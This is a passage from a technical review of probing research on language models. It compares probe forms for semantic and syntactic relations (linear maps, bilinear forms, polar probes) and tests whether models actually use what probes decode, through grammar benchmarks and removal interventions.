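A probe can also score badly because it is designed to detect a relation in the wrong form. This is less of a problem for a property of a single word, such as part of speech, because a linear probe only has to compute a weighted sum of the values in that word's hidden state. A relation holds between two words, so the probe's designer has to decide in advance how to combine their hidden states.

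Some forms of probe can't work at all, such as one that scores each of two words separately and adds the scores, as the linear probe of Björklund and colleagues in effect did. Other forms work only for some relations. A model could therefore represent who did what to whom clearly while a probe of the wrong form detects little.

### Four ways to combine two vectors

Let s be the hidden state of a relation's subject, such as "Paris", and o that of its object, such as "France". Researchers have tested four main forms:

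- Fixed offset: o ≈ s + v. Every relation has one vector v, and adding it to any subject gives the object.
- Linear map: o ≈ Ws + b. The matrix W can rotate, stretch or discard parts of the subject's vector before the offset b is added.
- Bilinear form: score = sᵀMo. A matrix M weights the products of the subject's and object's numbers, and a high score means that the relation holds.
- Distance plus direction: after a linear map B, the length of B(o − s) shows whether the two are related and its direction shows how.

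To see how these differ, suppose four people sit around a table, and a model represents Ann as (1, 0), Bob as (0, 1), Cem as (−1, 0) and Dee as (0, −1). The relation is "next person", so Bob comes after Ann, Cem after Bob, Dee after Cem and Ann after Dee.

The step from Ann to Bob is (−1, 1), but the step from Cem to Dee is (1, −1). The four steps add up to zero, so the average offset is zero and a fixed-offset probe finds nothing. A linear map that rotates each vector by 90 degrees gets every case right. So does the bilinear score s₁o₂ − s₂o₁, which is 1 for Ann and Bob, 0 for Ann and Cem, and −1 for Ann and Dee. Distance separates neighbours (1.41 apart) from people sitting opposite (2 apart), but the steps point in four directions, so no single direction shows who comes next.

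If the four people are in a row at positions 1, 2, 3 and 4, the next person is always one position higher, so a fixed offset works, and so does distance plus direction. The bilinear form fails because, for a given subject, its score rises or falls steadily along the row, so someone at one end always gets the highest score.

| Form | Around a table | In a row |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed offset | fails | works |
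| Linear map | works | works |
| Bilinear form | works | fails |
| Distance plus direction | finds neighbours but not their order | works |

Hidden states in real models have thousands of dimensions. When there are more dimensions than entities, a bilinear probe can usually fit any set of pairs, including random ones. A good score is therefore evidence that the hidden states encode the relation only if the probe is tested on entities or graphs it did not see in training.

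### A linear map for each relation

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for linear maps in GPT-J, an open GPT-style model, using 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts. Their maps were not trained on labels. For each of eight examples of a relation, they measured how small changes to the subject's hidden state in an earlier layer altered the final hidden state, from which the model predicts the object. Averaging over the examples gave W and b. The estimated W understated the size of the changes, so they multiplied it by a constant β:

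o ≈ βWs + b

They then tested how often this map led to the same next word as the full model. In 48% of the relations, it did so for more than half of the subjects. A fixed offset did worse. The map also did worse when applied to the subject's initial embedding, so the layers in between must add information about the subject.

For other relations, such as a company's chief executive, the linear map's answers often differed from the model's. Hernandez and colleagues tested only facts that GPT-J got right, so the model encoded the information but the map failed to capture it. This is direct evidence for the view, although these relations are facts about the world, not links within a sentence.

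A newer study by Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, complicates the explanation. They found a similar spread in OLMo-3-7B, where the linear map agreed with the model 87.5% of the time on the capitals of countries and 7.5% on people's fathers. To predict these figures without using the relations, they gave the model a neutral prompt such as "Russia is known for" and used a linear approximation to read off which words the subject's hidden state favoured. The higher the model's later answer ranked among these words, the better the linear map worked. Across 28 relations the rank correlation was 0.74, or 0.78 after controlling for the number of subjects per answer and the general frequency of the answers.

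So a linear map seems to work when the answer is prominent in the subject's vector. A country's hidden state contains clear information about its capital, while a person's seldom contains much about the father. In that case the father isn't stored in a complicated form at that point in the network, and the model has to retrieve or guess the name later. Rohweder and colleagues scored the map on whether it matched the model's answer, even when that answer was wrong, so some of the failures on fathers may involve facts the model never learned.

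The scores can also be too high, because both studies check only the first token of the answer. For the university a person attended, OLMo's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, and a map can predict that token without using any information about the person.

The result also depends on how researchers estimate the map. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) compared Hernandez and colleagues' method with a linear probe trained directly to reproduce the model's answers. The probe received only the hidden state of a sentence and had to match the probabilities the model gave each answer when it was also asked a question, such as whether the sentence was in the past, present or future tense. In a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's agreement with the model (F1) was 0.98 for the language of the sentence, above 0.90 for tense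 and for truth, and 0.88 for whether the sentence expressed an opinion. The older method came close only on truth, so a low score from it doesn't prove that no linear map exists.

However, the "relations" in this study are properties of individual sentences, and the probe never has to link two entities. The results by layer resemble those of other probing studies. Language and tense were easy to recover in early layers, while truth and opinion were easiest to recover in the middle layers.

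### A bilinear form in small models

The clearest case for the bilinear form comes from a study of the reversal curse, the tendency of a model trained on "A is the parent of B" to fail when asked who the child of A is. In *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models of about 206 million parameters from scratch on 1,000 invented families. Each family had ten members, described by 36 facts about who was whose husband, wife, father, mother, son, daughter, brother or sister. For half the families, the researchers left out all facts about fathers and mothers, which a model could infer from the rest.

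All the models learned the training facts perfectly, but their ability to infer the missing ones depended on the random starting point and on weight decay, a setting that penalizes large weights. Every model failed when weight decay was low, but when it was higher, some got nearly everything right while others still failed.

Kim and colleagues then compared one model that had overcome the curse with one that had not. They fitted three kinds of probe on 125 families and tested them on 125 others. People in a family shared a surname, and each relation had three possible answers within a family, so a probe that ignored the subject would be right a third of the time.

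In the successful model, the bilinear probe reached over 95% in the middle layers, while the fixed offset and the linear map stayed close to or below one third. Only the husband and wife relations had a clear offset. In the failed model, all three probes did badly. The bilinear probe was just as flexible there, so if its success had come from its own capacity, it should have succeeded on both models.

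The matrices also passed two tests they had not been trained for. Transposing the matrix for "husband", which swaps subject and object, produced a working probe for "wife". Multiplying the matrices for "husband" and "mother" produced one for "father", because a mother's husband is the father. Both new probes worked best in the same layers as the original probe.

A probe based on a linear map or an offset would have detected almost no trace of the relations, even though the model had plainly learned them. Still, the families were artificial, and Kim and colleagues say they have not shown how common such structure is in large pretrained models.

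The result also doesn't explain the gap Wu and colleagues found. Their probe, a simplified parser, already scored pairs of words in much the same bilinear way, and it used the same design for syntax and DM. It could therefore have expressed DM links stored in a bilinear form. Either the probe needed better training, or the links have some other form.

### The polar probe for meaning

The structural probe uses only distance, and its natural extension is to add direction. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) first applied this idea to syntax in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*. Their polar probe recovered the type and direction of syntactic links and performed nearly twice as well as the structural probe.

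The same approach has since been extended to relations of meaning by Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*. They wrote short descriptions of five kinds of structure:

- the order of variables ("x is greater than z")
- the layout of objects on a grid ("The ball is left of the plane")
- thematic roles, meaning who does what to whom ("The pilot follows the teacher")
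- family trees ("Amelia is the mother of James")
- metro maps ("The mall is one stop after the lake on line A")

Each description corresponds to a graph whose nodes are entities and whose links are typed relations. For entities i and j, the probe computes

δᵢⱼ = B(hⱼ − hᵢ)

where h is an entity's hidden state and B is a learned matrix. Each relation type r also has a learned prototype vector pᵣ. Training minimizes the sum L_s + λL_a, with λ set to 5.

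The structural loss L_s is 1 − ρ, averaged over graphs. Here ρ is the rank correlation between the lengths ‖δᵢⱼ‖ and the numbers of links on the shortest paths between the entities. The angular loss L_a covers only pairs with a direct link:

L_a = average of (cos(δᵢⱼ, pᵣ) − mᵢⱼᵣ)²

The target m is 1 if relation r runs from i to j, −1 if it runs from j to i, and 0 if the link is of another type. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for opposite ones.

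For "The ball is left of the plane. The ball is below the shirt.", an ideal probe could place the ball at (0, 0), the plane at (1, 0) and the shirt at (0, 1). The step from ball to plane matches a prototype (1, 0) for "left of" and is at right angles to a prototype (0, 1) for "below", so the angular loss is zero. The plane and the shirt are two links apart in the graph but only 1.41 apart in the space. The structural loss doesn't penalize this because it compares only the order of the distances.

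A probe could have guessed the relations from word order, because the texts mention related entities close together. The researchers therefore described each graph in many ways, shuffling the sentences and choosing at random between equivalent wordings, such as "James is the dad of Joseph" and "Joseph is the son of James". After the description they added a list of the entities in a fixed order, as in "Who are James, Joseph, and Amelia?", and read the hidden states there. The distance between two names in the list doesn't depend on how the entities are related. This deals with the bias towards nearby words that made syntactic probes hard to interpret.

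For each domain, the probe was trained on 30 graphs with 20 descriptions each and tested on 50 new graphs. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rank correlation peaked at about 0.80 for whether a relation exists and at about 0.50 to 0.70 for its type, depending on the domain. Both peaked around layers 12 to 15 of 32 and stayed fairly high in the later layers, unlike scores for syntax in earlier studies. A model with random weights scored close to zero.

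The scores improved during the pretraining of OLMo-7B and had mostly not levelled off by the last checkpoint. They also rose with size across the Pythia models, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Relation types in family trees were easy to recover in early layers, probably because names such as "James" and "Amelia" indicate gender.

The probe did worse as the graphs grew. Adding two entities cut the score for relation type by more than half in thematic roles and metro maps. Thematic roles are the closest of the five domains to the relations that DM and semantic role labels record, so this drop is relevant to the debate over syntax and meaning. Rewording the relations, such as using "assists" instead of "helps", had a modest effect, as did removing the introductory prompt that told the model what to work out. New entity names lowered scores more. Scores stayed well above chance, but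 the probe had evidently learned something about the 13 names in its training set as well as about relations in general.

A matrix B that mapped the hidden states into about 32 dimensions achieved most of the full performance, and two dimensions were enough to tell which way a "greater than" relation ran. The probes used largely different directions in each domain, though the directions for the order of variables overlapped with those for spatial layout. So there seems to be no general set of directions for "related to".

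### The steering test and the limits of flat space

Diego-Simón and colleagues also checked whether these directions affect what the model does. They asked Llama questions such as "Which variable is immediately greater than y?" and took the hidden state of the entity that was the correct answer. Then they translated the relation's prototype back into the model's own space and added it to this hidden state:

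h ← h + αsB⁺pᵣ

Here B⁺ is the pseudoinverse of B, which comes as close as possible to undoing B, α sets the strength, and s is 1 or −1. In the middle layers, adding the prototype made the correct answer more likely, and subtracting it made the correct answer less likely. Random damage to the hidden state would be unlikely to help in one direction and hurt in the other, so the directions have some influence on the answer. But the experiment compared each prototype only with its opposite. Testing other directions of the same length would show how specific the effect is.

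Ordinary errors provide similar but less complete evidence. When the probe got the types of relations wrong, the model also tended to give the correct answer a lower score. The probe's errors about whether relations exist showed no such link, even though the probe recovers existence best.

The polar form also has mathematical limits. Adding vectors gives the same result in either order, so a perfect polar code would put a person's mother's father and father's mother in the same place. No single direction can describe every pair among three sisters, so Diego-Simón and colleagues left siblings out of the angular loss. If two metro lines meet at two different stations, the vector between those stations must be the same along both lines, which is impossible if each line has its own direction. The researchers expected the code to hold only locally for family relations and metro maps, and metro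 maps did have the lowest scores for type.

The other three domains avoid such conflicts by design. The thematic-role graphs came from the same grid as the spatial layouts, with "helps" as a step in one direction and "follows" as a step in another. Nobody in these graphs can help two people, because both would have to occupy the same position. Real sentences have no such restriction, and the DM graph for "Mary helped John and thanked Bill" has to attach Mary to two verbs. The thematic-role score shows that Llama can represent who did what to whom in this form when the scene suits it.

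A fixed direction may not suit syntax perfectly either. Diego-Simón and colleagues point out in their 2025 study of syntactic probes that if a model encodes syntax on a curved surface, any strictly linear probe will distort it. The view therefore needs to explain why the forms of probe researchers usually choose suit syntax better than meaning, not just why they might fail on meaning.

### Relations in the arrangement of concepts

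All the forms so far involve a direct comparison between the two members of a related pair. A model could also encode a relation between two domains by arranging both in the same way, even if they lie in different parts of the embedding space. Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, tested this with water and temperature in Gemma 2 2B.

They first made a vector for each of 18 water words, such as "ice", "fog" and "boiling water", and for each Celsius temperature from −20 to 110. A concept's vector was the average hidden state over texts that expressed it minus the average over texts that didn't. The texts about water contained no numerical temperatures, and the texts about temperatures didn't mention water.

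Next they computed "moves", the differences between two vectors in the same domain. The move from icy to boiling water corresponds to the move from 1 °C to 100 °C. They then checked whether the two sets of moves have the same pattern of similarities. If the patterns match and icy-to-boiling resembles cold-to-hot more than cool-to-warm, then 1-to-100 should resemble 8-to-55 more than 15-to-35. The 49 moves in each domain gave 1,176 pairs to compare, and no step required a trained probe.

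At layer 10, the rank correlation between the two patterns was 0.62. Even random pairings of water words with temperatures would tend to give a positive correlation, because moves that share a starting point are similar in both domains. For example, the moves from ice to steam and from ice to fog both start from ice, and their counterparts both start from whichever temperature is paired with ice. The researchers therefore ran a permutation test, shuffling which water word went with which temperature and recomputing the correlation 5,000 times. The shuffled pairings averaged 0.31, half the correlation of the true pairing, and 95% of them were below about 0.41. No more than 0.02% did as well as the true pairing, so the two domains agree well beyond what the overlap between moves produces.

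The average cosine between a water move and its matching temperature move was 0.07, so the two domains barely share a "warmer" direction. Sparse autoencoders, a standard tool for finding shared features, also missed the connection. They break hidden states down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. None of the 20 strongest features for "boiling water" was among the 20 strongest for 100 °C.

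The researchers repeated the test on three common metaphors. In "argument is war", for example, "attack" corresponds to "criticise" and "surrender" to "concede". They used only texts about the literal meanings, so an attack was always an armed assault. All three metaphors passed the permutation test at all four layers tested in Gemma. The results for "importance is size" and "argument is war" also held at every matching layer of OLMo-3.1-32B and Qwen3-32B. The result for "ideas are food" is less secure. At layer 10 it stopped being significant when the researchers removed one pair, "swallow" and "accept", whose vectors had failed to make the model write about the concepts.

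The results for professions were mostly negative, with only two of the ten possible pairs among five professions passing the test. Medicine and law share roles, since a doctor, patient and clinic correspond to a lawyer, client and law firm. Their correlation was 0.84, but about 15% of the shuffled pairings correlated at least as strongly. With six roles per profession, there are only 720 ways to pair them, so the test has little power. Cowley and colleagues also suspect that professions are too similar for the method, since their vectors have much in common besides these roles.

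Their contrast between arrangement and direction needs qualifying, because matching moves were also somewhat parallel. For the metaphors, the cosines between matching moves were low, from 0.07 to 0.25, but each exceeded 95% of the shuffled pairings. The professions had higher cosines, from 0.25 to 0.55 at layer 10. So the step from doctor to patient points partly the same way as the step from lawyer to client, as in the old word-vector analogies. The arrangement matters most when the domains are far apart.

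In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on two sets of invented entities with the same network of relations, then asked for the counterpart of an entity in the other set. The models learned to do this only after their representations of the two sets had become aligned. They then found the counterpart by adding a roughly constant vector to the entity's representation. The researchers report similar signs in pretrained models, where the alignment develops from layer to layer instead of during training.

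These studies are more relevant to analogies than to semantic roles. They suggest that a probe trained on pairs from one domain may fail on another even if the model has aligned the two domains. Cowley and colleagues did not intervene on the alignment between water and temperature, so it is unknown whether a model ever uses it.

### Syntax and meaning across the layers of DeepSeek-V3

The choice of form also affects comparisons between whole sentences. In their study of DeepSeek-V3, Acevedo and colleagues combined the hidden states of a sentence's words into one vector either by joining them end to end, which keeps the order, or by averaging them. They measured similarity by checking whether sentences that are close neighbours in one set have partners that are also close neighbours in the other. The score is 1 if the nearest neighbours always match and 0 if the sets are unrelated.

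When the vectors were joined, similarity between sentences with the same structure was above 0.7 in every layer. Averaging the vectors instead lowered this similarity, but it stayed above 0.4. Averaging raised the similarity between paraphrases, which is highest in the middle layers. The choice of method therefore affects how strongly the model appears to represent syntax and meaning.

Two sentences count as having "the same structure" here if they share a sequence of parts of speech, which is an imperfect stand-in for syntax. For example, "She ate the mango with a spoon" and "She liked the twist in the plot" have the same sequence, but "with a spoon" modifies the verb "ate", while "in the plot" modifies the noun "twist". Acevedo and colleagues checked examples of their 96 sequences and found that each usually had one structure. Even so, a model could match such sentences by tracking the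 order of word classes, without building a syntax tree. Parts of speech are the easiest linguistic property to probe, so the high scores in early layers may reflect part-of-speech information more than fuller grammatical structure.

When the researchers removed the semantic component from the sentences, the similarity between those with the same structure hardly changed, but removing the syntactic component clearly reduced the similarity between paraphrases, especially in the middle layers. The researchers suggest that removing syntax also removes information about which noun goes with which verb, which is part of the meaning.

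Two further tests gave different results. One checked whether a linear classifier could identify the sequence of parts of speech. The other checked whether the correct paraphrase was among the three sentences closest to the original. The table gives the best score in any layer.

| Component removed | Sequence identified | Paraphrase in top three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Semantic | 0.85 | 0.66 |
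| Syntactic | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Semantic, from an unrelated sentence | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Syntactic, from another sequence | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Here, removing syntax made paraphrases slightly easier to find. Perhaps sentences with different meanings had looked alike because they shared a structure, and removing it helped separate them. So whether meaning relies on syntax in these vectors depends on the measure. The two components together account for at most about 40% of the squared length of the vectors in the middle layers. The rest may include syntax and meaning in forms that an average can't capture, along with much else.

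### Whether richer probes make success too easy

These successes may come from the probes and the texts. At its default size, the polar probe for Llama has about 2 million weights and learns from 600 short descriptions per domain. Kim and colleagues' bilinear probe has about 800,000 weights for each relation. Unlike ordinary newspaper text, the sentences follow a handful of patterns and contain little besides the relations the probe has to find.

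The controls partly address this. Both probes were tested on graphs or families they had not seen, and both failed on models that lacked the relevant training or ability. The polar probe needed only a small part of its capacity. It also worked on more natural descriptions of spatial layouts and on a version in four languages, although a language model wrote those texts too.

The strongest evidence against this view comes from probes with almost no capacity. In *LLMs Think with DAGs*, Zhong, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the structure of arguments in Qwen3 models. They represented each problem in logic, mathematics or programming as a graph that links premises to intermediate conclusions, and intermediate conclusions to the answer. Each probe learned a single direction in the hidden states. One predicted how deep a statement lies in the argument, another predicted the distance between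 two statements, and a third predicted whether one statement follows directly from another.

For each statement, the model received the problem's facts and rules, then the statement, but no worked solution. On the logic problems, the probes did best in the middle layers of Qwen3-14B, around layer 25. They did much worse when the model received the statement without the problem, and worse still with simple word counts in place of hidden states, so the wording of the statements can't explain the results. The probes' own capacity can't explain them either, because with shuffled labels the probes recovered almost nothing. Very simple probes for distance and direct links can therefore recover some abstract relations, at least between whole statements.

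None of these studies, however, compares meaning with syntax under equal conditions. The polar probe for syntax recovered links between words in ordinary sentences. In a separate study, the polar probe for meaning recovered relations from a list of names that followed a description designed to make those relations clear. Its correlation of 0.80 therefore doesn't show whether meaning or syntax is easier to recover. These studies also didn't test polar probes on natural text with semantic annotation, such as the DM graphs, so it is unknown whether a polar probe would reduce the 25% shortfall that Wu and colleagues found.

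A fair test would use the same model and sentences for both kinds of structure, with equal training data and graphs of similar size, and would try several forms of probe on each. If the gap between syntax and DM closed when each was tested with its best probe, that would strongly support the view. If a richer probe improved both equally, the form of the encoding would explain why scores are low, but not why they are lower for meaning.

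## Whether the model uses what a probe finds

All four explanations account for the same low scores on relations of meaning, but only the first attributes them to something models can't do. High scores are also uncertain evidence of what a model does, because the model might not use everything a probe can decode.

To find out whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers need evidence from outside the probe. They have compared probing scores with the model's behaviour, and they have altered hidden states to see whether its predictions change.

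### Probing scores and grammar tests in 32 models

If probes measure syntactic ability, models whose syntax trees are easier to recover should do better on grammar tests. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 32 open models, from a 14-million-parameter version of ELECTRA to models with about 8 billion parameters, such as Llama 3.1.

The grammar test was BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs covering 13 grammatical phenomena. Each pair has an acceptable sentence and a minimally different unacceptable one, such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". A model passes a pair if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so random guessing scores 50%.

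The researchers trained three syntactic probes on newspaper text: the structural probe, a variant that rotates and rescales the hidden states instead of compressing them, and a probe that picks each word's head. To reduce the influence of word meaning, they first subtracted each word's context-free embedding from its hidden state. They ran the best probe for each model on the acceptable BLiMP sentences, then fitted a straight line with one data point per model:

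BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probing score + error

With a slope β₁ of 0.5, a model whose probe was 10 points more accurate at placing links would be expected to score 5 points higher on BLiMP.

| Probe | Slope β₁ | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Rotating variant | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

Adjusted R² is the share of the differences between models that the line explains, corrected for chance. The structural probe explains about 5%, and no slope differs significantly from zero.

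Among individual phenomena, only agreement between a pronoun and its antecedent gave a significant slope, and only with the first two probes. All three slopes for subject–verb agreement, which should depend heavily on tree structure, were slightly negative and not significant. Agarwal and colleagues also trained a control probe to recover how similar two words are in GloVe, a set of context-free word vectors. This task requires no syntax, but the control probe predicted accuracy on irregular word forms about as well as the structural probe predicted accuracy on pronoun agreement. The positive result for pronouns may therefore be a coincidence.

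Most links in a syntax tree don't affect the choice between two sentences, so the researchers also looked at the ones that do. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", the model has to connect "aggravate" with "prints" and not with "vase". For most models, in three of four difficult sets, the structural probe got the critical link right and the model got the pair wrong, or the reverse, in roughly 40 to 60% of cases. Unrelated results would differ about as often. For example, if the probe and the model were each right 60% of the time, independently, one would be right and the other wrong 48% of the time.

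A modest relationship between probing scores and ability is still possible. The p-value for the structural probe implies a 95% interval for the slope of about −0.04 to 0.30, and several of the 32 models come from the same families. The study also did not probe for semantic relations. But if probing scores hardly track ability on syntax, which probes recover best, there is little reason to trust them as a guide to ability on structures that probes recover badly.

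Behaviour can also understate what a model represents. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports that probes trained to detect grammatical sentences generally did worse on BLiMP than the models' own probabilities, but did better on some of its sets for nearly every model.

### Knowledge that doesn't reach the answer

*Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) studies one such case. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary would leave, but in "John promised Mary to leave", John would. Picking the nearest noun therefore works for "told" but not for "promised". A DM graph records the unstated subject of "leave" and a basic syntactic tree omits it, so the test lies on the border between syntax and meaning.

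The researchers wrote 48 such sentences in English, Chinese and German, half of each type, and measured the same choice between two people in three ways. Behaviour is how often the model gives the right answer a higher probability, averaged over a question format and a paraphrase format. For the output-layer score, they applied the model's output layer to each layer's hidden states and checked which name scored higher. The third measure is the accuracy of a linear probe. The output-layer score and probe accuracy are both for the best layer.

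| Model | Behaviour | Output layer | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, base | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, instruction-tuned | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-14B, instruction-tuned | 0.79 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, base | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, instruction-tuned | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-4 E4B, base | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4 E4B, instruction-tuned | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

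The largest gap between a model's answers and its probe's came from the small instruction-tuned Qwen model on "promised" sentences in the question format, where the model was 25% correct and the probe 90%. The type of verb determines the answer, so the probe only had to learn which verbs behave like "promise". On verbs it had not seen in training, its accuracy on these sentences fell from 90% to 47%. The probes for the other small models failed in the same way. Only the probe for Qwen3-14B stayed accurate, falling from 99% to 97%, so the claim that a model encodes the relation is secure only for that model.

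The gap between what the probe finds in Qwen3-14B and what the model answers depends on the question's format. The model chose the right paraphrase for 58% of the "promised" sentences, while the probe got all of them right. In two other formats, with the options shown in both orders, the model got 94% and 96% right, but in another it got 50%. Much of its apparent failure therefore seems to come from the format. The smallest base model did better on "promised" sentences than on "told" sentences in the question format (71% against 38%), which doesn't fit Lu and colleagues' suggestion that models default to the nearest noun when they answer.

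They also tried to change the answers of the small instruction-tuned model. Adding the probe's direction to its hidden states corrected no wrong answers at any strength, but replacing them with hidden states from another sentence corrected some. In two base models, replacement worked best at or near the layer where the probe did best, but in two instruction-tuned models it worked best about ten layers later. The hidden states therefore influence the answer, but not through the direction that the probe found. Steering with polar probes did shift answers, so a probe's direction sometimes affects the output.

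*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes a similar gap for a semantic relation, the direction of cause and effect. A linear readout recovered this direction from hidden states even when the model's yes-or-no answers didn't reflect it. The readout also reversed when the researchers reversed the relation in a matched text, so it didn't depend only on the wording.

### Removing a property

An older way to test use is to delete a property from the hidden states and see what breaks. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property, then removed the directions that it relied on. For a single direction w of length 1, this means

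h ← h − (w · h)w

so that every hidden state has the value zero along w. They trained a new classifier on what was left and repeated the process until no classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they passed the altered hidden states to BERT's output layer and measured how often it still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed an equal number of random directions.

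In the version below, BERT could see the word it had to predict, and without any removal it was right 94% of the time.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine parts of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
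| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are easy to decode, but removing them did not hurt BERT's word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have finished using them in earlier layers. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with how much removing a property hurt prediction, though six data points could reveal only a very strong correlation. Removing information about named entities, which concerns meaning, did hurt prediction.

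The method is known to remove too much. Taking out 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions leaves only 30, so the drop to 7% is hardly evidence about dependency labels. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for dependency labels and the two sets of parts of speech. This time, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for dependency labels and fine parts of speech.

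They then tried two more precise methods. Mean Projection removes one direction per label, the difference between the average hidden state of words with that label and the average for the other labels. Removing these 41 directions for dependency labels cut word accuracy from 94.1% to 79.5%, while removing 41 random ones left it at 94.0%. LEACE, which provably removes all linear information about a property, cut accuracy to 86.8%. So BERT's word predictions seem to rely on dependency labels, or on something closely correlated with them, but much less than the original figure suggested.

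*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) shows that a probe still gives some weight to correlated features, even in a setting designed to favour a clean result. Linear methods can also remove too little. When Elazar and colleagues deleted coarse part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points, so the model had rebuilt most of it.

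Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both kinds of error. They altered BERT's representation of whether a subject was singular or plural, then used separate probes to check whether the change was complete and whether it had left the number of another nearby noun intact. Every method had a tradeoff between these two goals, and none was reliable in all layers. Switching a property to another value, such as singular to plural, worked much better than removing it.

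Later interventions also distinguish what a probe can decode from what affects the output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) examined a probe that detects true statements in Gemma-2-9B. Removing features that both the probe and the model relied on flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs, compared with 6% for features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random features. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that nesting depth and distance were easy to decode from models trained on brackets, but removing the directions the probes used had almost no effect on behaviour. The same happened with sentences built from templates.

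*Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) tested attention heads that link verbs to their subjects. Disrupting these heads affected syntactic predictions significantly more than disrupting random heads did, but only on one of two measures. A weak effect from such a disruption doesn't prove that a model makes no use of syntax, because the model may get the same information in other ways.

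### Predicting hidden states from linguistic features

Removal tests measure effects on behaviour. The encoding probe of Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, instead measures representation variance, as Lampinen and colleagues did, but for several sets of linguistic features at once. A linear regression predicts a word's hidden state from all the sets together. The researchers then leave out one set and fit the regression again:

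contribution = variance unexplained without the set − variance unexplained with all sets

Suppose all the features together leave 40% of the variance unexplained, and this rises to 44% without syntax and 55% without word vectors. Syntax then contributes 4 points and the word vectors 15. Variance that either set could explain counts towards neither, because when one set is removed, the other still explains it.

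Unlike an ordinary probe, this method separates correlated features, so the measured contribution of syntax includes only what the words don't already explain. In BERT and the speech model wav2vec2, syntactic features made a contribution of their own, so their decodability is not just a by-product of word identity. Word vectors contributed more than syntactic features in every model.

The method also puts different properties on a common scale. An ordinary probe of wav2vec2 identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer, yet speech sounds explained more of the variance in the hidden states. In the top layers of a version finetuned to recognize speakers, speech sounds were still decodable but explained almost none of the variance. Lampinen and colleagues had found this pattern in small artificial networks, and here it appears in a model trained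 on real speech.

Shen and colleagues point out that their result shows statistical association, not cause, and that a set's contribution depends partly on how many features it has. Their syntactic set includes a word's part of speech and dependency label, but also its position and the length of the sentence. They did not include semantic relations, so the experiment cannot show whether these account for less of a hidden state than syntax does. Adding DM links as another set of features would test that directly.

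### Grammar tests where syntax meets meaning

*The Grammar of Transformers* gives the broadest view of behaviour, with 3,074 results from 337 articles. In its BLiMP figures, models did better on formal grammar than on phenomena that also involve meaning. Median accuracy was above 85% for every kind of agreement, but below 75% for binding (which noun a pronoun can refer to), argument structure, negative polarity items such as "ever", control and raising, quantifiers, and island effects, which limit where a question word can come from. Ellipsis was an exception, as several models matched or beat people on it, but BLiMP tests only a few cases, and these may be easy.

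The pattern is less clear in a wider set of 1,557 results in 113 languages. In a regression that controlled for model and language, parts of speech and agreement were easier than average, though one study supplied 77% of the agreement results. Negation and argument structure were harder than average, but so was hierarchical structure, which is a matter of form.

The review's search ended in July 2025, and BERT alone accounts for 30% of its results, or 58% with its variants. The medians are therefore evidence of a real difference in the models that researchers had mostly studied by then, many of them small. They don't show that the strongest models of 2026 have the same weakness. Larger models and models trained on more data did better on BLiMP, and the best one matched or beat people in seven of eleven categories. None of these categories directly tests whether a model can tell who did what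 to whom.

The review's probing results differ from its behavioural ones. Of 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information, with no clear difference between phenomena. Publication bias towards positive results may explain part of that rate. The count is also too coarse to contradict Wu and colleagues. It classes each study only as a success, a failure or mixed, so shortfalls of 14% and 25% could both count as successes.

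### What one can infer from a probing score

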